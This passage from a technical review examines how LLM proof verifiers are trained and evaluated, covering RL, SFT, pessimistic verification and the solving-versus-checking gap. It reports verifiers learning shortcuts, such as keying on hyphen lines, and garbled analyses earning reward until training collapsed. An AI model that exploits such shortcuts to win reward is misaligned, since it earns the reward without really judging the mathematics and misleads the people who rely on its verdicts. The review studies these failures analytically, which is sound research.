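3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest grade that any analysis gave it, that grade becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives review, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

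This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

Unlike the majority vote that *ScalePRM* used, this procedure lets a few readings outweigh many. For the wrong AIME solution that 38 of 50 checks accepted, the 12 rejections would go to review and could decide the label if their objections held up. The procedure relies on reported faults being easier to confirm than new ones are to find. But if every reading misses a flaw, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept others like it.

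The proof-writing model also learned to judge its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues had it follow each proof with a self-assessment, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. If the proof is bad, the model earns 0.24 for accurately rating it as bad and nothing for rating it perfect.

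For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the results and found that the model had fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of all the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This suggests that passing all 64 analyses is good evidence that a proof of a contest problem is correct. The results don't show the TPR or TNR of a single analysis, or how well the verifier would judge proofs by other models.

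### Two thousand expert annotations

Kong and colleagues do report both rates, and they report them for each component they added. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with RL on about 2,000 expert annotations of advanced proofs. They tested it on 94 proofs from VerifierBench that they had kept out of training, scoring only the verdict:

| Verifier | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Balanced F1 |
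|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| RL, reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| RL, reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| The same, plus extra annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| The same, plus repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| The same, accepting only if all of 8 readings accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, untrained by the researchers | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 |
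| GPT-5.5-xhigh, untrained by the researchers | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

RL on verdicts alone mostly made the model stricter. Its rejection rate rose by 15.7 percentage points on invalid proofs, but also by 10.6 points on valid ones. The percentage of invalid proofs rejected plus the percentage of valid proofs accepted, which is 100 for a verifier that guesses, rose only from 127.7 to 132.8.

The third row adds meta-verification by using the rationale-checked score from VerifierBench as the reward, so a correct rejection with poor reasons earns only 0.5. This changes what the verifier should do when a proof looks suspect but it can't find a flaw. If the proof is valid with probability q, accepting it earns q on average and rejecting it earns 0.5 × (1 − q), so accepting is better whenever q is above 1/3. With a reward for the verdict only, accepting is better only when q is above 1/2.

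The new reward should therefore make the verifier more lenient in doubtful cases. But the verifier rejected 4.8 percentage points more of the invalid proofs and accepted slightly more of the valid ones, which suggests it got better at finding errors. In DeepSeek's experiment, by contrast, meta-verification didn't make the grades more accurate. The 4.8-point increase may not mean much, since it is only about two proofs if half of the 94 are invalid.

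### Why more errors in the data made the verifier worse

Training on extra expert annotations lowered the verifier's balanced F1 from 69.0 to 66.4. Kong and colleagues had chosen to annotate proofs on which the verifier's readings disagreed, and most of these contained errors. Suppose 75% of the doubtful proofs in training are invalid. A verifier that can't tell them apart then earns the reward three times in four by rejecting them all, so RL teaches it to reject when in doubt. On a test set where half of the doubtful proofs are valid, the same habit makes it reject many valid proofs. In the experiment, the share of valid proofs the verifier accepted fell to 56.8%.

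To restore the balance, Kong and colleagues had the models that wrote the flawed proofs revise them, using the correction the experts had suggested for each error. After strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the results, they added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training set as valid examples. If 1,500 of the original 2,000 proofs were invalid, this would raise the valid share from 25% to 53%.

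This was by far the most effective step. The share of valid proofs accepted rose by 24.6 points, while the share of invalid proofs rejected fell by only 2.8. If the verifier had merely become more lenient, it would have rejected far fewer invalid proofs. One possible reason for the improvement is that a repaired proof closely resembles its flawed original in style, length and method, so the verifier has to look at the mathematics to tell them apart.

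Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that balance matters. They trained verifiers on 20,904 proofs, about two thirds of them valid, and rewarded only the verdict. Their breakdown by type of error implies that the smallest verifier, with 8 billion parameters, rejected about 44% of invalid proofs before training and about 57% after. It accepted about 90% of valid proofs both times. So RL on verdicts doesn't have to make a verifier reject more valid proofs. The accuracy of the largest verifier, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

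### Why eight readings are not eight opinions

The last component of the verifier by Kong and colleagues is pessimistic verification, which accepts a proof only if every reading accepts it. If the eight readings erred independently, a valid proof would pass all eight with probability 0.814⁸, or about 19%, and an invalid one with probability 0.23⁸, or about one in 128,000. The measured rates are very different:

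| | One reading | Eight readings, if independent | Eight readings, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | under 0.001% | 15.0% |

An invalid proof that passes one reading therefore has about a 65% chance of passing the other seven. The verifier repeats its errors, which makes the method practical, because if the errors were independent, the method would reject four in five valid proofs. The repetition also limits the method, because more readings would catch some of the remaining invalid proofs but not those whose flaw the verifier never notices.

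The method comes from Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, who used it without any training. They argue that a single reading is unlikely to find an error, so a majority vote tends to overrule a reading that does. In their tests, majority voting hardly changed the results, while rejecting a proof after any objection kept improving them as the number of readings grew.

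Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, it raised the balanced F1 of GPT-5-mini from 76.8 to 83.3 on 1,000 olympiad proofs. The share of valid proofs accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, and the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from about 66% to 81.6%. The gain of 6.5 points is larger than the 3 points Kong and colleagues got from eight readings. Checking the parts separately may make the readings less alike, or the trained verifier may have had less room to improve because training had already made it stricter.

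Huang and colleagues also reviewed by hand the cases in which a model rejected a proof that the human graders had passed:

| Model | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false rejections were correct. The samples are small, and the reviewers were researchers promoting the method. But the result points to a problem for RL from expert grades. When a grader misses a real flaw, the verifier gets full reward for overlooking it too and none for finding it. As verifiers approach the graders' accuracy, more of the training signal will be wrong in this way.

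### How much of the lead over GPT-5.5 is real

The trained verifier's final score of 82.1 is 11.5 points above that of GPT-5.5-xhigh, a much stronger model overall. Kong and colleagues scored the untrained models on single readings, but the trained verifier's eight readings explain little of its lead, because it reached 79.1 with only one. GPT-5.5-xhigh would probably gain little from pessimistic verification, because it already rejected more than a third of the valid proofs.

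The test set has only 94 proofs. If half are valid, the final verifier accepted about eight more valid proofs than GPT-5.5-xhigh and rejected about two more invalid ones. The acceptance and rejection rates each have a standard error of about six percentage points, so the verifier's lead is probably real but could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

A more serious concern is that the training and test proofs may address the same problems. Kong and colleagues collected their training proofs by having additional models attempt the problems in ProverBench, the proof-writing half of their benchmark. At least 31 of these problems also appear in VerifierBench, where they account for 91 of the 888 proofs. They kept the 94 test proofs out of training, but they claim only that the verifier generalises to "unseen proof trajectories", which means new proofs but not necessarily new problems. If a test problem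 also appeared in training, the verifier may have learned from a repaired, correct proof of the same statement. This could explain part of the large gain from the repaired proofs.

The verifier may also have had a reference solution for each of the 94 proofs. It gets one when it grades ProverBench, but models tested on VerifierBench don't, and it is unclear from the description of the 94-proof test which setup was used. All three untrained models in the table were stricter on the 94 proofs than on the full set of 888. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, for example, accepted 76.1% of the valid proofs among the 94, compared with 95.2% in the full set. Reference solutions could have made the models stricter, but so could a sample with more debatable proofs. If the verifier did see reference solutions, its score is not evidence about verification without them, which is the subject of the 2025 claim.

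Yang and colleagues offer cleaner evidence on these points, because they tested on 238 proofs for 51 questions kept out of training, and their verifiers see only the problem and the proof. Training improved accuracy by 5.2 to 9.9 points, and larger models gained more. So RL improves verification on new problems, but their 8-billion-parameter verifier still accepted about 43% of the invalid proofs.

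### Better judgement or a stricter standard

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, ran the most sceptical test of this kind of training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with RL on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection that human judges had graded. They tested it on 204 proofs from recent competitions, and also tried two prompts on the untrained model:

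| Verifier | Valid accepted | Accepted proofs that are valid | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard prompt | 99.96% | 22.9% | 37.2 |
| Untrained, stricter prompt | 87.1% | 57.6% | 69.3 |
| After RL, standard prompt | 94.6% | 54.0% | 68.8 |

The F1 here is ordinary F1, which depends on the base rate. RL nearly doubled the score with the standard prompt, but a prompt from another research project did just as well without any training. RL also made the model less sensitive to the choice of prompt, which is useful, but this only makes an existing ability the default.

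A second test used solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. Of the solutions that the verifier accepted, 60.4% had the right answer before RL and 62.6% after, a difference within the noise. The share of right-answer solutions that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. Faulty reasoning probably justified some of these rejections, but 37% of the solutions that the trained verifier accepted had wrong answers and so could not be valid. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned a stricter standard, such as rejecting proofs that lack justifications, and didn't get much better at judging the mathematics.

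Training data can encourage a verifier to use shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marks a proof as correct only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the text contains a line of three hyphens. It was right on 65% of the Open Proof Corpus test set, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. A reward based on the verdict reinforces such shortcuts as readily as it reinforces mathematical judgement.

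OPC-R1-8B, a verifier that other researchers trained on the same corpus, may have learned some of them. Yang and colleagues found that it judged 82.0% of the corpus's test proofs correctly but only 64.6% of their own test proofs. The model it was trained from scored 71.6% on their proofs. Their own verifier of the same size improved on both sets. They had deliberately varied the problem sources, the models that wrote the proofs and the way they prompted those models. When they removed most of the variety in prompting, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9%, although the training set also shrank to a third of its size.

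These results suggest that RL on a few thousand grades can improve a model's judgement or just make it stricter, depending on the data. Kong and colleagues' repaired proofs and Yang and colleagues' varied proofs seem to have improved judgement somewhat.

### What RL adds to supervised fine-tuning

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two methods for a verifier. Its Agentic Verifier checks a solution in two passes. One pass works from the premises to the conclusion to check whether each step follows. The other works back from the conclusion to check whether the solution has established everything it needs, which can expose a missing case or a violated condition. In each pass, the model plans its checks, carries them out one at a time with up to three short Python programs, and gives a verdict.

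Qwen3-4B was trained as a verifier in two stages. The first was rejection-sampling fine-tuning on 15,000 checks that reached the right verdict. The second was RL on another 50,000 samples, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The labels came from problems with known answers, not from expert grades.

Each model had to pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem. On 500 MATH problems, the untrained Qwen3-4B picked a correct solution 72.4% of the time and the fully trained verifier 79.0%. On Chinese university entrance problems, the figures were 51.9% and 57.4%. Even without training, the two-way procedure helped, by up to 2.6 points on the entrance problems. SFT improved on that, and RL after SFT did best.

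This ranking favours RL, but the second stage also added more than three times as much new data as the first. A fair comparison would have trained the SFT model on the same 50,000 samples. The gains also came with longer checks, about 8,300 tokens each, compared with 2,600 for a plain verifier.

Other projects chose between the methods without measuring the difference. Yang and colleagues tried SFT on the analyses that larger models wrote while labelling the proofs. They report, without figures, that this made the verifier's reasoning worse, probably because the verifier copied quirks of style, so they used only RL. Kong and colleagues describe no SFT stage, and Shao and colleagues started from a model already trained with SFT on mathematics and code.

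Wu and colleagues combined rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RL over several rounds, using more than 40,000 expert annotations by the end. Without access to the answers, their 32-billion-parameter verifier scored an F1 of 75.5 on their own test set before training, then 75.4, 79.0 and 83.1 after successive rounds. The results don't show which method was responsible for the gains.

RL has some advantages for this task. Experts usually provide a grade and a short comment, not the long chain of checks that SFT would need as a target. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can train on the model's own checks instead, but it discards those with the wrong verdict. RL uses these too, by making them less likely. RL can also use graded rewards. If 16 sampled checks of a proof all correctly reject it, a reward for the verdict alone gives the model nothing more to learn, but a reward for the reasons still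 makes the checks that found the real flaw more likely.

RL is also less stable, which is why Xu and colleagues avoided it for FARE. Yang and colleagues ran into this instability with standard GRPO, which gives each word more weight in a short response than in a long one. Untrained verifiers tend to accept proofs in a few words and reject them at length, so training amplified the quick acceptances until the verifier wrote almost nothing. A common alternative weighting led to rambling responses, so Yang and colleagues blended the two.

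They also found that garbled analyses sometimes reached the right verdict and earned a reward. Once this began, the model could collapse within 5 to 10 updates. To prevent this, they had another model withhold the reward from analyses with repetition, loops or abrupt conclusions. This affected 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in a sample.

RL also has difficulty correcting errors that a model makes every time. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied this in models that solve problems. SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised accuracy on their hard test problems from 31.1% to 78.5%. RL after SFT added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 points on less familiar ones. They suggest that the errors left after SFT were mostly the same in every attempt, so GRPO had little to compare.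 In the eight-reading experiment, the trained verifier of Kong and colleagues also repeated many of its errors, so further RL on the same grades might not remove them.

None of these projects compared SFT alone with RL alone on the same model and graded proofs. SFT could reproduce much of what RL does here. A developer could have the model write many analyses of each graded proof, keep only those whose verdict matches the grade and whose reasons a meta-verifier confirms, and fine-tune the model on those. The expert grades and balanced data may therefore matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

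These verifiers support the 2025 claim only if "instruction tuning" means more than SFT, because their developers relied on RL for much or all of the training. The broader meaning is reasonable, since RL is now a routine part of how developers train reasoning models.

The claim that verification is "low-hanging fruit" is somewhat better supported. Four undergraduates took about 90 hours to grade 864 competition proofs for Yang and colleagues, with at least two people reading each proof. At that rate, 2,000 annotations would take around 200 hours, though advanced proofs and detailed comments would take considerably longer. That is little work by the standards of AI development. But to get good results, the developers also had to reward sound reasons, balance valid and invalid proofs, and keep the training stable.

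## Whether learning to solve and learning to check are the same skill

If models learned to check reasoning by getting better at solving problems, which developers already train them to do, they would not need separate training as verifiers. Whether they learn it this way depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: that solving and checking are distinct skills, so a model can have one without the other; that training carries over from checking to solving but not the reverse; and that the gap between the two skills remains as models get larger. The evidence for distinct skills is fairly strong. One-way transfer has so far appeared mainly in small models, and there is little evidence that the gap remains in larger ones.

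### Rewarding only solving or only checking

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen and colleagues tested training to solve and training to check separately. They used GRPO to train two copies each of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems. One copy earned rewards for solving the problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers matched the answer key.

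At each step, the copy that learns to check starts by answering 128 problems eight times each. Most of these 1,024 attempts tend to be wrong early in training and right later, so training on all of them would reward the model for rejecting everything at first and accepting everything later. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only 128 attempts per step, half right and half wrong. They also spread the attempts over many problems and dropped problems the model never solved.

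They then had all the models judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often the verdicts were right.

| Model size | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's checking, and it made the middle model's checking worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is a "persistent asymmetry" between the two skills. But on this test, the advantage of training to check shrank as the models got larger, from 16.4 points to 10.5 and then to 0.7. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained 4.4 points from learning to solve and 5.0 from learning to check. Three models from one family can't establish a trend, but these results are some evidence against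 a persistent gap.

The asymmetry may last longer when models judge their own solutions. In the paper's plot, self-checking stays flat during training while solving improves, but the plot covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy without true positive and true negative rates, so it doesn't show whether the trained models became better at catching errors or just accepted more solutions. Because the labels cover only final answers, the experiment provides little evidence about detecting bad reasoning behind a right answer.

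Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, found an even larger difference with another RL method. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own solutions correctly 26.8% of the time after training on solving alone, and 74.5% after training on both skills. The first figure is below 50% partly because the model had to give one of three scores, for a right, wrong or missing answer, which it hadn't been trained to do. The second figure may overstate the model's ability to check. Even the 7-billion-parameter model trained on both skills solved only 42.9% of the test problems, so it could have been right about 57% of the time by calling every solution wrong. This strategy would work even better for the smaller model, which solves fewer problems, and the published algorithm has no balancing step to discourage it.

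### What learning to check does for solving

More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that models trained only to check solutions could solve about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and in far fewer words. Both results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to check: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens per solution | Trained to check: tokens per solution |
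|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

This comparison has no row for the untrained models, so it is hard to tell how much either kind of training helped. A separate test with majority voting does include the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 52.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. Matching the model trained to solve was therefore not a high standard, at least at that size. Chen and colleagues think the solutions from the model trained to check were shorter because a model that checks well wastes less text on empty double-checking. But training to solve may instead have lengthened the solutions, while training to check barely changed their length.

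A test with planted mistakes gives better evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert errors into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, and each model had to continue from there. The model trained to check reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve did so only slightly more often.

One likely reason for the transfer is that models often check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this habit in models asked to write out their checks. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the model receives the question and the answer but not the reasoning, which would leave it few other ways to check. Rewarding correct verdicts would then also reward correct solving, but rewarding solutions doesn't teach a model to give verdicts. If this is right, the one-way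 transfer is better evidence about how models check final answers than about how they check reasoning in general.

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) found a similar transfer with SFT. They took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from the web, had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer, and trained models only on the critiques. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original answers, on answers GPT-4o had approved, and on GPT-4o's own answers. The table shows average problem-solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

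| Starting model | Untrained | Best of the three sets of answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The advantage of critiques doesn't come simply from learning from a stronger model, because one of the comparison sets contained GPT-4o's own answers. It doesn't come from their length either, since shorter critiques still brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.2%. But a critique also suggests how to repair a solution, so these models did see examples of good solving.

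Training on 50,000 critiques improved the models' solving but did not make them dependable checkers of their own work. When Wang and colleagues had them criticise and revise their own answers, they did worse than when they answered directly, because they overlooked real errors and flagged correct solutions. Flaws in the training data may partly explain this, since about 20% of the critiques in a sample of 50 contained inaccuracies. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary instruction tuning on critiques may not be enough to produce a reliable verifier.

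Ma and colleagues trained models to check their work while solving problems, by fine-tuning them on sequences in which the model attempts a problem, checks the attempt and tries again if the check fails. They preferred checks that don't solve the problem again. For example, if 27 plus twice a number is 39 and the proposed answer is 6, the check substitutes 6 and confirms that 27 + 12 = 39. They excluded failed attempts from the training loss, so the models learned the checks and the final solution but not the mistakes.

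After SFT on 3,111 such sequences, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, up from 51.0%. Little of this gain can be credited to checking, because training on the same number of long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview gave 80.2%, a difference of seven problems. The starting score also seems to understate what the model could do. On GSM8K, Ma and colleagues measured 58.3% for the model before SFT, while Wang and colleagues measured 91.6%. When Ma and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B this kind of SFT, its average over seven benchmarks rose only from 36.6% to 36.7%.

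Their RL results complicate the idea that learning to check improves solving but not the reverse. After SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's checks were right 61.6% of the time and caught 66.8% of its wrong answers. RL that rewarded only the final answer raised these figures to 66.5% and 70.1%. Rewarding each check as well raised accuracy further, to 74.6%, but the model then caught only 64.8% of its wrong answers, so the gain came from accepting more right answers. A reward for solving can therefore improve checking if the model checks its work along the way and its final answer depends on those checks.

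For stronger models, learning to check may do little to improve solving. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) used RL to train Qwen3-8B as a verifier, and its solving accuracy on two AIME contests rose only from 77% to 78% and from 66% to 68%. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports larger gains, but it trained a model to improve its solutions using a verifier's feedback, not to check solutions itself. On the hardest problems, the accuracy of that model's first attempts, made before any feedback, rose from 10.7% to 14.7%.

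### Strong provers as checkers

Kong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two skills in leading models. They had 11 models prove the results in 31 doctoral-level problems and check 91 proofs of those results from VerifierBench. They then compared the models' rankings on the two tasks using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Proving skill had a correlation of 0.21 with balanced F1, but 0.78 with TNR and −0.49 with TPR. The table shows six of the models, with the checking scores adjusted for the quality of the reasons given.

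| Model | Proving | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.1 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

The correlations are compatible because balanced F1 also depends on how many valid proofs a model accepts. Better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs but also more valid ones, and the two effects largely cancelled out. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover and rejected the most invalid proofs, but it accepted barely half of the valid ones. Its balanced F1 was therefore slightly below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much weaker prover that rejected fewer invalid proofs but accepted nearly every valid one.

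It is probably partly true that proving ability teaches a model to find errors and that only its strictness needs adjusting, but the 0.78 overstates this. Because poorly reasoned rejections earn half credit, a model that rejected every proof for worthless reasons would score 50 for rejecting invalid proofs, more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Strictness also doesn't follow from proving ability alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally good at proving, but one was a strict checker and the other a lenient one. The correlation of 0.21 is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 models, two of which are the same model at different settings, so the true correlation could be zero or moderate.

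The models' mistakes also suggest that solving and checking are separate skills. In the larger proof-writing test, only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs were marked wrong mainly because the argument was incomplete or referred incorrectly to an earlier step. As a checker, it missed 25 such flaws. It was checking proofs by many different models, so it saw more of these flaws than it produces, but avoiding an error in its own proofs evidently didn't ensure that it would notice the same error in others.

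*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined where four small language models solve and check sums such as 5 + 8 = 16. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. These models mostly worked out the sum in the higher layers but checked the stated result in the middle ones, before the correct result was fully available. The check relied heavily on components that test whether the numbers in the text match. When the researchers fed information from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models detected many more errors.

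This is good evidence that a model can compute a result without using it to check one. But this separation doesn't necessarily make a model check badly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 60% of the test pairs correctly, while the mathematics-specialised version of the same size got about 99%. The results may also differ for longer reasoning, because a model that writes out its own calculation before giving a verdict can read the result from its own output.

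### Facts and the opposite gap

Models tend to be better at checking facts than at answering questions about them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap arises by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models trained only on sentences that stated the facts. They learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. So models gain some ability to check facts just by learning them.

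When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now false. Training on correct solutions could have a similar weakness, since it gives a model no examples of what to reject.

The gap also appears in leading models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, for an average of 84%. Comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates the gap, because guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing on open ones. But if the model judged some scores correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest, the first group would have to be 68% of the total to reach 84%, which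 is still more than 50%. The gap remained with more reasoning but closed on topics covered more widely on the web.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational gap, where a solution is easier to check than to find, and an aesthetic gap, where a reader can recognise good writing without being able to produce it. A mathematical proof requires both knowledge and computation, so results about facts shouldn't be applied to it directly.

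The choice of measure can also create an apparent gap between solving and checking. *Hard2Verify* had three models check their own olympiad solutions and found that they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that called every step correct would judge exactly the share it had written correctly, so the result shows that the models checked better than this baseline. It doesn't establish that checking is easier than solving, or that the models would be reliable verifiers.

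### Whether the gap lasts in larger models

Lu and colleagues compared 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks and found that better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers. This fits Chen and colleagues' result for their 7-billion-parameter model. But better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers when these came from themselves or from models in the same family. The errors a strong solver still makes are presumably the ones it judges to be correct.

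Better solvers also gained no more than weaker ones from filtering their own answers. But a model that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, so this isn't clear evidence of a lasting gap. Lu and colleagues also suggest that newer models leave less for a separate check to do. They searched solutions for phrases that suggest self-checking, such as "wait" or "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5, so their results may not apply to models that have learned to check while they solve.

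A gap between solving and checking seems most likely to last in proofs. Shao and colleagues remark that training on final answers leaves models weak at checking proofs, and the strongest provers in Kong and colleagues' comparison still made many mistakes as checkers. Those mistakes don't show that larger models check worse than they solve, since a proving score and a balanced F1 aren't on the same scale. Settling the question would take an experiment like Chen and colleagues' with much larger models and graded proofs. Until then, developers can expect models that solve better to check somewhat better, but they can't rely on better solving to set the right standard for accepting a proof, which has to come from examples of what to accept and what to reject.

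## What theory says about learning a verifier and the cost of its mistakes

The number of training examples a verifier needs depends on which mistakes its users can tolerate. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyze this mathematically in *Verify to Amplify* for verifiers that check reasoning one step at a time. They distinguish soundness errors, where the verifier accepts a bad step, from completeness errors, where it rejects a good one. For whole solutions, these correspond to false acceptances and false rejections.

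### Learning by elimination

Their model starts with a set of candidate verifiers. Each candidate is a fixed rule that accepts or rejects a step, given the problem and the earlier steps. One candidate is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner sees a problem and a solution, and either names the first bad step or accepts the whole solution. An expert then reveals the first bad step, if there is one, and the learner discards every candidate that gives a different answer. The solutions can come from any source, including a generator that reacts to the verifier's verdicts.

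A simple strategy is to follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a learner that starts with 1,024 candidates makes at most ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept a bad step has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects. A wrong rejection may eliminate only that one candidate, so in the worst case the learner rejects 1,023 good steps before it finds the right verifier.

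Tolerating a few soundness errors makes learning much faster. For 1,024 candidates, the bound that Balcan and colleagues give works out as follows:

| Soundness errors allowed | Most errors of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2025)*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers the easier case where all solutions come from one fixed source. Even in this case, learning a verifier that never accepts a bad step can take about as many examples as there are candidates.

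### From a weak generator to a stronger one

Balcan and colleagues then use the learned verifier to guide a search:

1. The generator proposes the next step of a solution.
2. If the verifier rejects the step, the generator tries again.
3. If the verifier accepts it, the step becomes part of the solution and the search moves on.
4. If the verifier rejects too many proposals in a row, the system answers "I don't know".

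Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each step right one time in five. On its own, it writes a correct solution about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 35 proposals per step, it succeeds more than 99% of the time and averages about 50 proposals in total.

A learned verifier is not perfect, so the developer trains it during the search itself. An expert judges the proposed steps, and the verifier updates when it errs. Let S and C be the largest numbers of soundness and completeness errors that the learning method can make, and let ε be an error rate that the developer chooses. With high probability, the finished system satisfies

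chance of a wrong solution ≤ ε × S / (S + C).

If S is 1, C is 99 and ε is 10%, the system gives a wrong solution to at most 0.1% of new problems. The verifier's errors make the system answer "I don't know" to up to 10% of new problems, in addition to those the generator can't handle. A method that never makes soundness errors never gives a wrong solution, but it may need a very large training set, because the number of training problems needed grows roughly in proportion to (S + C) / ε.

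Some failures are unavoidable. Balcan and colleagues construct a case with n rare problems, each containing a step whose correctness the learner can't infer from the other problems. After m training problems, the system still fails on a share of new problems at least proportional to n / m, either by giving a wrong solution or by answering "I don't know". Halving this minimum failure rate takes twice as many training problems.

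They also show that the source of the training examples matters. In their constructed case, a verifier trains only on records of a generator working with a perfect verifier. A perfect verifier never rejects a good step, so the records don't include what the generator does after such a rejection. It starts proposing one particular bad step that the records almost never contain. The trained verifier eventually rejects a good step and then has to judge this bad step with almost no training examples of it. It makes far more soundness errors than a verifier trained on its own interactions, unless it rejects good steps at a substantial rate.

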